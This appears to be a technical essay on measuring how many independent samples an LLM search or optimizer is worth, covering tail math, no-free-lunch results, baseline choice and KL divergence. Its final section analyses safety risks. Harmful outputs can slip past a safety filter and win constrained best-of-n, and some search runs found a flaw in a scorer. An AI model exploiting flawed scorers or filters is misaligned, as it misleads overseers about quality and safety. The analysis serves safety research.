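Many scores look Gaussian near the middle because they are sums of many small parts, and part-by-part selection does best on such sums. Suppose the score is the sum of 42 independent Gaussian parts with equal standard deviations, and the search draws each part ten times and keeps the best. The best of ten Gaussian draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The 42 gains add up to about 65 times the standard deviation of one part, but the standard deviation of the whole sum is only √42, or about 6.5, times that of one part. The result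 is about 10 standard deviations above the mean, which best-of-n would need about 10²³ samples to match. The search used as many part-draws as ten complete samples, the best of which would average only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

The same procedure is equivalent to far fewer samples if each part's score has the 1/s² tail. An ordinary part then averages 2 and the best of ten averages about 5.7, so the search raises the total from about 84 to about 238. A random sample reaches 238 roughly once in 600 draws, because a single part with a score of about 156 can match what the search gained by improving all 42. With scores like these, a sequential search may be equivalent to only hundreds of samples.

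A tail can also change shape too far from the mean for ordinary sampling to reveal it. The number of correct bits in a random 100-bit string has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so 75 correct bits is 5 standard deviations above the mean. The bell curve and the exact calculation both give 3.5 million samples for this result, so someone who had drawn several million strings would have seen nothing wrong with the bell curve. All 100 bits correct is 10 standard deviations above the mean. The bell curve gives 1.3 × 10²³ samples for this, but the exact count is 1.3 × 10³⁰, about ten million times higher.

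### Scores that give a search nothing to follow

The mutation algorithm works because every correct bit raises the score. Suppose instead that the score is 1 for the target string and 0 for every other string. A failed attempt then rules out only the string that was tried. Problems like this are called needle-in-a-haystack problems.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) show in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that if the target is equally likely to be any of N candidates, any search that never repeats a candidate takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average. For 100-bit candidates, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and the average is about 6 × 10²⁹ tries. Independent draws can repeat, so they take 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average. The best possible search is therefore only about twice as fast as random sampling.

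A deceptive score can be worse than no feedback. Suppose the score counts the wrong bits, except that the fully correct string gets the top score of 101. The mutation algorithm then climbs steadily to the string with every bit wrong, which scores 100. From there, only a copy that flips all 100 bits at once would improve the score, and the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Random sampling would find the correct string far sooner. But the all-wrong string's equivalent count by rank is still 2⁹⁹ samples, because only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings score 100 or more. The count accurately measures how rare such a high score is, but here a high score usually means that most of the bits are wrong.

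Tree search can fail in a similar way. In the 20-step example, if the checker rejects the right first option and passes a wrong one, the search can use the rest of its budget refining an answer that was wrong from the first step. Best-of-n with a reliable final check is slow, but the faulty first-step check doesn't affect it.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready introduced in 1997, show that scores don't help a search on average if every function from candidates to scores is equally likely. Under that assumption, all search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average. An algorithm that climbs toward higher scores finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves toward lower scores. A search that beats random sampling on some functions must do worse than random sampling on others.

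Igel and Toussaint proved, as Everitt and colleagues report, that the theorem holds if and only if any two functions with the same histogram (the number of candidates that get each score) are equally probable. In other words, knowing how many good candidates there are must give no information about where they are. The 100-bit matching score violates this condition if it is more likely than a scrambled version of itself. Its good strings lie close together, and the mutation algorithm exploits that. Felsenstein used the same kind of smoothness to explain how the Weasel program could do so well.

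The uniform assumption is hard to defend, because nearly all functions under it are close to random noise, unlike real scoring rules. Everitt and colleagues replace it with a universal distribution, in which a function's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that generates it. Under this distribution there is a free lunch, meaning some algorithms do better than others once the set of candidates is large enough.

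However, Everitt and colleagues prove that this free lunch is limited. Whatever the algorithm, the average number of tries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is because a score function can be simple but nearly impossible to search, as needle-in-a-haystack functions are. A program for one only has to specify where the needle is, so these functions keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the set of candidates becomes.

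This second result can be a weak limit on search because the constant of proportionality can be tiny. For an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, it may be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the theorem would then guarantee only that the search takes at least about one try. Everitt and colleagues call the result mainly theoretical. It allows for searches worth 10³⁰ samples but does not show which scores make them possible.

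### How much can one bit of feedback do?

If the advantage comes from feedback, how much a search gains should depend on how much feedback it gets. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents on LessWrong, conjectured that a system that observes one more bit about its environment can perform at most one more bit of optimization. He measured optimization by giving the system a random goal and seeing how much information about that goal someone could recover from the outcome.

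The conjecture is false. Suppose a 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that has observed the password gets the whole message through. One that hasn't has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. Fifty bits of observation therefore unlock a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would raise the ratio without limit. A follow-up post, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023), gives the answer to Wentworth's question as "arbitrarily many" and then considers what must be given up for the gain.

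Some replies to Wentworth objected that a lock is a special case, because a password is useless until someone builds the channel and attaches the password to it, and most of the world does not work this way. Others answered that a little knowledge often has large effects, such as knowing which catalyst to use for making fertilizer.

The same trick doesn't work on the equivalent sample count, because the count measures how much a search raises the chance of a result. Wentworth himself argued in the discussion that a system that can't observe something can always guess it. This gives a bound for searches. If a search receives m yes-or-no verdicts and we replace each with a coin flip, the flips have a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of all matching the real verdicts. When they do, the blind search does exactly what the real one would have done. Overall, the blind search therefore succeeds at least 1/2ᵐ times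 as often as the real one.

If every step comes from the base model, the blind search returns a base sample, because coin flips decide which steps to keep, regardless of their content. So m verdicts can't raise the chance of any result by more than a factor of 2ᵐ, and each bit of feedback adds at most one bit of selection. The password example gains exactly 50 bits, since knowing the password raises the chance of opening the channel from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to 1.

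The bound also applies to the mutation algorithm, whose blind version returns a random string. The algorithm needs at least 100 comparisons to find the target with certainty. It takes about 1,220 because most comparisons provide very little information. When one bit is still wrong, about 270 copies in 271 fail to fix it, so failure is the expected result. The 20-step search needs at least 67 verdicts but takes about 200 for the same reason.

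An equivalent sample count of 10²⁰ is more plausible than it looks. Reaching it takes at least 67 yes-or-no answers, and a suite of 100 separate tests can supply that many in a single run if the search can learn something different from each test.

### Theorems that separate parallel from sequential sampling

Several recent results compare the two kinds of sampling for language models. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones on graph reasoning tasks. Its sequential method is longer reasoning rather than a search guided by scores.

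Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, study a search closer to the evolutionary kind. The model generates complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the search puts earlier answers into the prompt. They assume that the model learned from a mixture of sources with different styles, and that it infers the style from the answers in its prompt. If one style produces the best answer much more often than the others, showing the model good answers should shift it toward that style.

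Suppose one style makes up 1% of the training data and gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, while the other styles never give it. A base sample then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the best answer. Yu and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that no parallel method can be sure of doing well with fewer than about 100,000 samples, apart from a small allowance for error. They prove that the limit for sequential methods is about 1,000, the number needed if the model wrote only in the best style. The sequential limit is strictly lower than the parallel one whenever the styles differ.

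The separation is far smaller than in the 20-step example. A style that makes up 1% of the data contributes at least 1% of its success rate to the base model, so switching to it entirely can raise the success rate at most 100-fold. In this theory, feedback helps the model choose a style once, not each part of the answer, so the gains don't multiply across parts.

To get near the limit, Yu and colleagues propose a search that adds an answer to its history only if the reward exceeds a threshold. In the version they analyze, the history enters the prompt once it contains m good answers. Collecting them takes n̄ base samples on average. If best-of-n needs M samples and M is larger than n̄, the search needs about M* + √(n̄(M − M*)) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M* is the sequential limit. If five good answers are enough and one base sample in 200 is good, n̄ is 1,000, and the search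 in the example needs about 11,000 samples instead of 100,000.

If M is smaller than n̄, the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving, because best-of-n would probably find the best answer before the search had collected enough good ones. Sequential search should therefore help most on hard problems. The theorem also assumes that high-reward answers are clearly more typical of the best style than of any other. If the reward model scores wrong answers higher, the same feedback can shift the model toward a worse style.

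Yu and colleagues tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 128 generations per problem. A sequential method that kept recent answers regardless of their reward did slightly worse than best-of-n on the three easier levels and substantially better on the two harder ones. The method with the reward threshold beat best-of-n at every level. The first method's results fit the idea that history helps on hard problems, but the theorem doesn't account for all of the second method's gain, because it predicts no advantage on easy problems.

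## When is the equivalent count well defined?

An equivalent count is well defined only if the base distribution is fixed and can produce outputs as good as the search's, and the score distinguishes those outputs. The search's results must also vary from run to run as best-of-n's would, and the draws they are compared with must be independent. The six-digit task has exact equivalent counts because it has a single prompt, a known probability for every string and a score that anyone can check. Most real searches lack at least one of these.

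### A fixed base distribution

The prompt in an evolutionary search changes with the archive, and it may also include error messages and a human-written starting program. The best-of-n baseline could therefore use any of several prompts. One is the task description alone, which Oved and colleagues used for their pool of independent samples. Another is the search's first prompt, which also includes the starting program.

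These two baselines can give very different counts. Suppose a search returns a program that the model would match once in 10 million samples given only the task description, but once in 10,000 samples if also given the starting program. The search is worth about 23 bits by the first baseline and 13 by the second. The starting program accounts for the 10-bit difference.

Even the first prompt may differ between runs. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer* (2026), all searches on a given task start from the same population of programs, but the parent programs for each prompt are drawn at random from the best fifth of the population, with fitter programs more likely to be drawn. Anyone using the first proposal as a baseline would therefore have to redraw the parents for every sample.

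The search's own candidates make a poor baseline pool. *EvoFlux* drew its best-of-18 comparison from such a pool. The best of 18 candidates has a tail probability of 1/18 within its own pool, so its waiting-time count is 18 regardless of how good the search is.

Hints in the prompt also affect the count. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The system's default prompt includes the best known result and advice on where to put the larger circles and which optimization routines to try. All three runs with this prompt reached the best result from an earlier paper on the system, compared with one of three runs that used a minimal prompt and the same starting program. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure a success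 rate. The same hints would probably help independent samples too, so if only the search gets them, the count reflects the prompt writer's knowledge as well as the search.

Gideoni and colleagues also reformulated another problem, an inequality in which a smaller bound is better, so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method they tested, including plain independent sampling, reached 0.3521 with the old formulation and 0.3482 with the new one on the same $20 budget. A count that compared a search using the new formulation with samples using the old one would mostly measure the benefit of the new formulation.

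The sampling settings can change the count just as much. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and at temperature 1 the model chooses between a right and a wrong option for each, picking the right one 80% of the time. It gets the whole answer right once in 87 samples on average. With the same model, prompt and answer, halving the temperature squares the odds for each token, from 4:1 to 16:1, and the count falls to 3.4. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the original odds, and the count rises to about 3,300.

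### What would have happened without the search?

Choosing a baseline was already the hardest part of Yudkowsky's measure. Stuart Armstrong questioned what it means to leave out the optimization when the outcomes are states of the whole world. The world includes the optimizer, so a world without it always differs from a world with it. Calling a result "one of eight equally likely outcomes" therefore requires a rule for matching worlds that contain the optimizer to worlds that don't. This is much less of a problem for language models, because their outcomes are texts, and a given text is the same outcome whether a search or a single sample produced it.

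A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued in the comments that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but working out how much harder is close to what the measure was supposed to do. Another reader objected that someone who knew exactly how an optimizer worked would not find its results surprising, so nothing would count as an optimizer to that person. A third replied that the probabilities describe a world without an optimizer, whatever the observer knows. This dispute hardly arises with a language model, because the base distribution depends on the model and its settings, not on anyone's beliefs.

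Counting every possible action equally also makes the result depend on whether similar actions are merged into one. Alex Mennen pointed this out about levin's C-score in a comment on *A universal score for optimizers*. For example, if only one of ten buttons is good, a random press finds it with a chance of one in ten. If the nine useless buttons count as a single action, the chance is one in two.

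Tim Tyler noted a related problem, that enlarging the set of possible answers raises the score even if the task gets no harder. In Armstrong's version of the example, an agent must print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it obviously prints 0. Printing 0 scores 33 bits if the printer can print ten digits and 66 bits if it can print twenty.

A language model's base distribution avoids both problems because it doesn't weight all outputs equally. If a model writes the same program with 100 different sets of variable names, the total probability is the same whether they count as one program or 100. A model that has to print the smallest number it can will nearly always print 0, so printing 0 is worth about one sample on either printer.

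Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied to levin by suggesting another baseline, in which a random program for a universal computer chooses the actions. Shorter programs are more likely, much as in the universal distribution that Everitt and colleagues used for score functions. Simple behavior, such as always printing 0, then has a reasonable probability however many digits the printer has. But nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, and they depend on the programming language.

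### A tail probability above zero

If the base distribution contains nothing as good as the search's result, best-of-n can never match it and the count is infinite. Ordinary sampling settings can cause this by giving some tokens a probability of zero. For example, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p (nucleus) sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It repeats this for each token it generates, setting all other probabilities to zero and rescaling those it keeps.

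In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the early language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96% after the words "My name". Top-p sampling with p set to 0.95 then keeps only "is", so the model can never continue with "was". Top-p sampling can remove a token with a probability of up to 1 − p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the tokens that a sampler can't reach at a given point the "excluded region". Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, also has one.

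Excluding one token doesn't usually make the count infinite, because the count only requires some output that scores at least as well. For example, a program that can't use one kind of loop at a given point may work just as well with another. The count becomes infinite only if every output that scores that well contains an excluded token.

This can't happen in a tree search that uses the same truncated sampler, but it can happen in an evolutionary search, because an earlier program in the prompt may make an excluded token likely enough for the sampler to keep it.

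Without truncation, the softmax function, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. A token with a 4% chance then multiplies the count by 25 instead of making it infinite.

However, a finite count can still be too large to use. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that with astronomically many samples, even tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one particular 100-token answer would take about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Their experiments used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which doesn't guarantee a correct solution even with unlimited samples.

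### A score that can tell outputs apart

Suppose the score is pass or fail, and a fraction p = 0.2 of base samples pass. By the waiting-time rule, a search that returns a passing program counts as 1/0.2 = 5 samples, however good the program is. The success ratio q/p can't exceed 5 either, because the search's success rate q is at most 1.

Ties also complicate the maximum-likelihood rule. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n when outputs can share a score. The formula implies that best-of-n returns an output with a given score with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, where a is the share of the base distribution that scores lower and b is the share that scores the same or lower.

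If 20% of sampled programs pass and the search's output also passes, then a is 0.8 and b is 1, so the probability that the best of n samples matches the output's score is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This keeps rising with n, so the maximum-likelihood count is infinite. If the output fails, the probability is 0.8ⁿ, which is highest at the smallest n allowed. The probability peaks at an intermediate n only when the output's score is between the two extremes. For example, if 60% of samples score lower than the output and 30% tie with it, the peak is at n = 3.9, whereas the waiting-time rule gives 2.5.

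A finer score removes the cap. If the team ranks passing programs by running time, the fastest 1% of them are one in 500 of all samples, so a search that finds one is equivalent to 500 samples instead of 5.

Ties at the bottom of the scale matter less, but the equivalent count still depends on whether failed outputs count as samples. In Cloudcast, a task studied by Oved and colleagues that involves planning large data transfers, 38% of the independent draws returned an error and no score, and only 4,898 of the 8,000 programs were usable. A result that one in 10,000 usable programs would match therefore takes about 16,300 draws to match, counting failures.

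Equivalent outputs can also get different scores. If running times vary by chance, 1,000 copies of the same program will get 1,000 different scores, and the luckiest copy will look like a one-in-a-thousand result. In their study of seeds and iterations, Oved and colleagues used a transaction-scheduling task with a new random workload for each evaluation, so they evaluated each seed's best program again to remove the effect of luck. Rounding errors cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Gideoni and colleagues treat two results as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance.

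### Search results that vary like best-of-n's

As noted earlier, the maximum-likelihood rule works poorly for a search that gets stuck in half its runs. Other ways of summarizing such a search can give very different equivalent counts. For example, a search might land at the 90th percentile in half its runs and find a one-in-a-billion output in the other half.

| Method | Equivalent sample count |
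|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood over many runs | 19 |
| Matching the average percentile | 19 |
| Average bits of selection | 100,000 |
| Average of the waiting-time counts | 500 million |
| Even odds of a one-in-a-billion output | 690 million |

The maximum-likelihood estimate of n is the reciprocal of the average of −ln u, which is about 1/0.053, or 19. Matching the average percentile also gives 19, because the runs average the 95th percentile, as best-of-19 does. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the poor runs, because the 99.9999999th percentile is hardly any higher than the 99th.

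*Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead averages the bits, defining an action's optimization power as the expected number of bits over its possible outcomes. Here the poor runs achieve 3.3 bits and the excellent ones 29.9, which average 16.6 bits, or about 100,000 samples. The last two rows depend almost entirely on the excellent runs.

None of these counts describes the search well. Best-of-19 would end up at or below the 90th percentile in 14% of its runs, whereas the search does so in half, and it would find a one-in-a-billion output only about once in 50 million runs. Best-of-690-million would match the search's chance of an excellent result but would almost never return an output at or below the 90th percentile. If a team can run the search ten times and keep the best output, it should care about the excellent runs, because it has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one. With only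 one run, it has an even chance of getting an output that ten samples would match. Reporting the two kinds of run separately would be clearer, with half worth about 10 samples and half worth about a billion.

Real searches can be uneven in this way. On Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX was the worst of three strategies with one seed and the best with forty. It averaged 1.19 (in thousandths) with one seed, against 1.33 and 1.50 for the other two, and 1.82 with the best of forty, against 1.52 and 1.59.

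On transaction scheduling, two of the forty seeds of another strategy, AdaEvolve, found a flaw in the scorer, and its best program scored 21,277. AdaEvolve's single-seed average was 4,766, the highest of the three strategies. If both seeds that found the flaw scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

### Draws that are independent of each other

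The formulas for best-of-n assume that one draw doesn't affect another. This assumption fails if the model writes ten candidates in a single response, sees its earlier answers, or starts several solutions from the same half-finished one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply a correction from survey research. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them is less informative than interviewing ten strangers. If ρ is the correlation in correctness between two attempts, then n attempts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is the effective number of samples. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones and a million to just under 10.

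The formula is exact for estimating a success rate, but Bay and Yearick make clear that it doesn't apply to best-of-n, which needs only one good output. Suppose a prompt contains a random hint that sets the success rate for a whole batch of attempts to either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. The average is 10% and ρ is 1/36. A batch of 1,000 attempts is then worth about 35 independent attempts for estimating that average, but about 490 for finding at least one success. Using 35 as the best-of-n equivalent would understate the batch's value by a factor of 14.

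Ordinary repeated sampling from a fixed prompt has almost no such correlation. *When More Sampling Hurts* compares five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The estimated correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.0007. The median number of different answers per problem was only about 13, but independent draws can repeat each other. The tail probability already reflects how common each answer is.

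When different problems are pooled, attempts at the same problem are correlated because they share its difficulty. In logs of 10,000 attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, this correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a benchmark average, 10,000 attempts at one problem therefore provide only about as much information as two independent attempts.

Pooling problems with different pass rates can also badly distort an equivalent count. Suppose half the problems on a benchmark have a pass rate of 50% per sample and the other half 0.1%, and a search solves 80% of each. Best-of-n needs about 920 samples per problem to solve 80% overall, because it solves nearly all the easy problems but must also solve 60% of the hard ones. Calculating the count from the average pass rate, about 25%, gives only 5.6 samples. Calculating a separate count for each problem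 avoids this mistake, and shows that the search is equivalent to 2.3 samples on an easy problem and about 1,600 on a hard one.

### Repeating one good choice

A search can also get an enormous count by repeating the same choice. *A universal score for optimizers* shows this with its game of picking a number from 1 to 10, where picking 8 once scores 1.7 bits. If the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times, a random player has only a 15% chance of matching or beating its total, so the agent scores 2.7 bits. Ten rounds score 8.5 bits and a hundred score about 64, equivalent to more than 10¹⁹ random sequences. The count grows because the random player has to get lucky again in every round to keep up with an agent that found one fairly good answer and repeated it.

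Levin suspected this was a flaw in the definition, not a sign of a better optimizer. Kosoy replied that her baseline of random programs solves the problem, because a program that always picks 9 has some fixed probability and beats the agent however many rounds they play. If that probability is one in a million, the agent's score can never exceed 20 bits.

A language model may also repeat itself, which has the same effect. Suppose the model plays the whole game in one response, and in 10% of its responses it picks a number at random and uses it in every round. Then at least 3% of its responses use a number of 8 or higher in every round, so the agent's result is equivalent to at most about 33 samples, even after a million rounds.

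When a search covers several separate problems, the equivalent count depends on whether best-of-n chooses one sample for all of them or one for each. A search worth 1,000 samples on each of ten unrelated problems is worth 10³⁰ samples if a single sample has to match the search on all ten, but only about 10,000 (1,000 per problem) if best-of-n can choose a separate winner for each.

### Why two counts may not multiply

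If a search is itself best-of-N, the best of M runs is equivalent to exactly N × M samples. For example, Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of N from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² from the original, and they use this to train a model in stages. If a model learned to imitate its own best-of-2 perfectly and then did so nine more times, it would match best-of-1,024 from the original model.

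The commenter who proposed the maximum-likelihood count in 2012 doubted that this would hold for processes that only resemble best-of-N. In the uneven search, the maximum-likelihood count is 19 for one run and about 9,700 for the best of ten runs, far more than the 190 that multiplying by ten would give, because the best of ten is nearly always a one-in-a-billion output.

The product can also be too high. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k samples was correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Each draw from the trained model was therefore worth more than one base-model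 sample at k = 1, but less than one at k = 128.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests a reason. Training can make a model's outputs less diverse, so some of the base model's rare solutions no longer turn up even in large samples. Suppose model A solves every problem on a benchmark 5% of the time. Training turns it into model B, which solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest. B's average success rate is 40%, the same as best-of-10 from A. Best-of-10 from B solves half of the problems, which A can do with 14 samples. If the counts multiplied, it would match best-of-100 from A and solve 99% of them.

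Both stages must also use the same score. Suppose a team picks the best of 1,000 outputs by one score, repeats this 1,000 times, and then picks the best of the winners by an unrelated score. The result is equivalent to the best of only about 1,000 samples on the second score, not a million.

### What a stated count should include

A count that someone else can check or compare should come with:

- the model version, the temperature, any top-p or top-k truncation, and the maximum output length;
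- the full baseline prompt, including any hints, starting program or earlier outputs;
- what one sample consists of, such as an answer to a single problem or to a whole set;
- the score, and how it handles ties, failed outputs and random variation;
- whether the baseline draws were independent;
- the matching rule, and whether the count describes a single output or the search's results over many runs;
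- the number of search runs, an interval for the count, and how the results varied between runs;
- the search's budget and its unit, if the report also gives an exchange rate.

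## If the scores match, do the outputs and the risks match too?

A search and best-of-n can reach the same score with very different outputs. Many outputs may score as high as the one the search returned, and the search may favor some of them far more than best-of-n would. There are three ways to convert this difference into a number of samples, and they can give vastly different answers.

- The score count is the waiting-time count used earlier, 1/p(s).
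- The KL count is the n at which best-of-n departs as far from the base distribution as the search does.
- The exact-output count is the average number of base samples it takes to get the very same string.

The KL count is named after the KL divergence. The density ratio is how many times more likely an output is under the search than under the base distribution, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the search returns. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

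### How far best-of-n departs from the base model

A base sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n samples lands at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n selects only by score, so an output at percentile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the base distribution. For n = 10, this ratio is 0.02 at the median, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top. It never exceeds n, because best-of-n can return an output only if one of the n draws produced it.

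The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Since −n ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1, ln u averages −1/n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which comes to 10 nats. For large n, the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each extra nat requires e (about 2.7) times as many samples.

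The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives it as an upper bound that also holds when outputs tie. If a model can write only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so its KL divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

### The score sets a floor

Suppose a search always returns an output that scores at least s, and a base sample scores that high with probability p. The simplest such search draws base samples until one scores at least s. This makes each qualifying output 1/p times as likely as it is in a single base sample, so the search's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/p).

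Any other search that always reaches s returns outputs from the same group, but in different proportions. Its density ratio for an output is 1/p times the ratio between its own probability for that output and the simple resampler's. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

KL from the base distribution = ln(1/p) + KL from the resampler.

The last term can't be negative, so the KL divergence is at least ln(1/p), the logarithm of the score count. A search whose output always scores in the top one-millionth has a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats.

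If the search reaches s in only a fraction r of its runs, the floor is lower, at r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)). For example, a search that reaches a one-in-a-million score in half its runs could have a KL divergence as low as 6.2 nats.

This is also why the KL count is higher than the score count even for the resampler. Always landing in the top 10% takes 2.3 nats, and best-of-n needs 26 samples to diverge that far from the base distribution. Best-of-10 diverges less because it reaches the top 10% in only 65% of runs. When p is small, the KL count of a search that always reaches s is at least about e/p.

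The score does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose a search always returns the same string, which is at the 90th percentile and has a base probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. The search's score count is 10. The string's density ratio is e³⁰⁰, so the search's KL divergence is 300 nats, and best-of-n would need about 5 × 10¹³⁰ samples to reach the same divergence. Reaching the top 10% accounts for 2.3 of the 300 nats, and always choosing the same string from that group accounts for the other 297.7.

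A procedure can also move far from the base distribution without using scores. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it writes the same output every time. If that output has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ at the original temperature, the KL divergence is 40 nats and the KL count is about 6 × 10¹⁷, even if the output is no better than average.

### Why the exact output is the wrong thing to count

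A base probability of e⁻³⁰⁰ is ordinary for a long text. A 300-token answer has this probability if the model gives each token a chance of about 37% on average (the geometric average, since the chances multiply), and almost any other answer of that length would be about as unlikely. Calculating a sample count from the rarity of the exact string would therefore give around 10¹³⁰, even for a single sample drawn with no selection.

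Rarity therefore has to refer to all outputs at least as good as the one returned. The KL divergence avoids the problem by taking the average of −ln(base probability) over the outputs a procedure returns and subtracting the procedure's entropy, which measures how varied those outputs are. For plain sampling the two terms cancel, because the individual outputs are very unlikely but also very varied. A search that always returns one string has an entropy of zero, so its KL divergence is the full −ln(base probability) of that string.

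The table compares four procedures, assuming that every output has a base probability of around e⁻³⁰⁰. The score counts are for the median run.

| Procedure | Score count | KL count | Exact-output count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base sample | 2 | 1 | about 10¹³⁰ |
| Best-of-10 | 15 | 10 | about 10¹³⁰ |
| Resampling until the output is in the top 10% | 20 | 26 | about 10¹³⁰ |
| Always returning one string at the 90th percentile | 10 | 5 × 10¹³⁰ | about 10¹³⁰ |

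KL divergence from the base model limits how much a procedure can improve the responses, but a large divergence doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a procedure with a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average quality by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 could gain at most 3.4 standard deviations, and it comes close, gaining 3.2, if it ranks the responses perfectly. The search that always returns one string could gain up to 24.5, but a result at the 90th percentile is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so nearly all of that search's divergence does nothing to raise the score.

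### How much harm can selection add?

A score usually leaves out some things people care about. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer to limit the damage this can do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it crashes the market. If the agent looks for the most profitable plan, it might choose one that causes a crash.

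A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. The resampler above is a quantilizer with q = p. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. This holds for any kind of harm that can't be negative, however badly the score measures it. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong introduction to quantilizers, says that quantilizing is the only way to get this guarantee for every possible goal.

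Jeremy Gillen's *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) extends the bound to any procedure that reweights a base distribution, with q defined as the average weight divided by the largest. Best-of-n gives an output at percentile u a weight proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, which averages 1/n and is at most 1. So q is 1/n, and best-of-n multiplies expected harm by at most n.

If one base sample in a billion is harmful, best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output in at most one run in a million. This bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the base rate, and a rate this low is hard to verify. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion requires about three billion samples, none of them harmful.

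Best-of-n can come close to this bound if the harmful outputs get the highest scores. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a procedure that discards the samples a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. If 1% of samples are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the procedure returns an unsafe output about 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500. In the paper's experiments with language models, unsafe results rose with more samples because the unsafe outputs that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

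A search that computes the same number of scores has no such guarantee. A tree search with ten children per node and 20 levels can make an outcome up to 10²⁰ times more likely. If a harmful output starts with a one-in-a-billion chance, multiplying that by 10²⁰ gives a number far above 1, so this limit doesn't rule out harm in every run.

Suppose a program is harmful if it uses one particular option at each of nine steps, and the model picks each of these options one time in ten, so the base rate of harm is one in a billion. If the checker that guides the search wrongly scores these nine options highest, the search finds each of them in about ten draws and returns a harmful program nearly every time. If one base sample in 1,000 still matches that program's final score, the search is equivalent to best-of-1,000 by score, but it causes harm about a million times as often as best-of-1,000 does.

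If the final score had the same flaw as the checker, a program with all nine options would rank among the top one in a billion. The score count would then be about a billion instead of 1,000, which would be a warning sign. The count doesn't reflect the danger when the search selects for something the final score doesn't measure.

### Would matching the KL divergence be safer?

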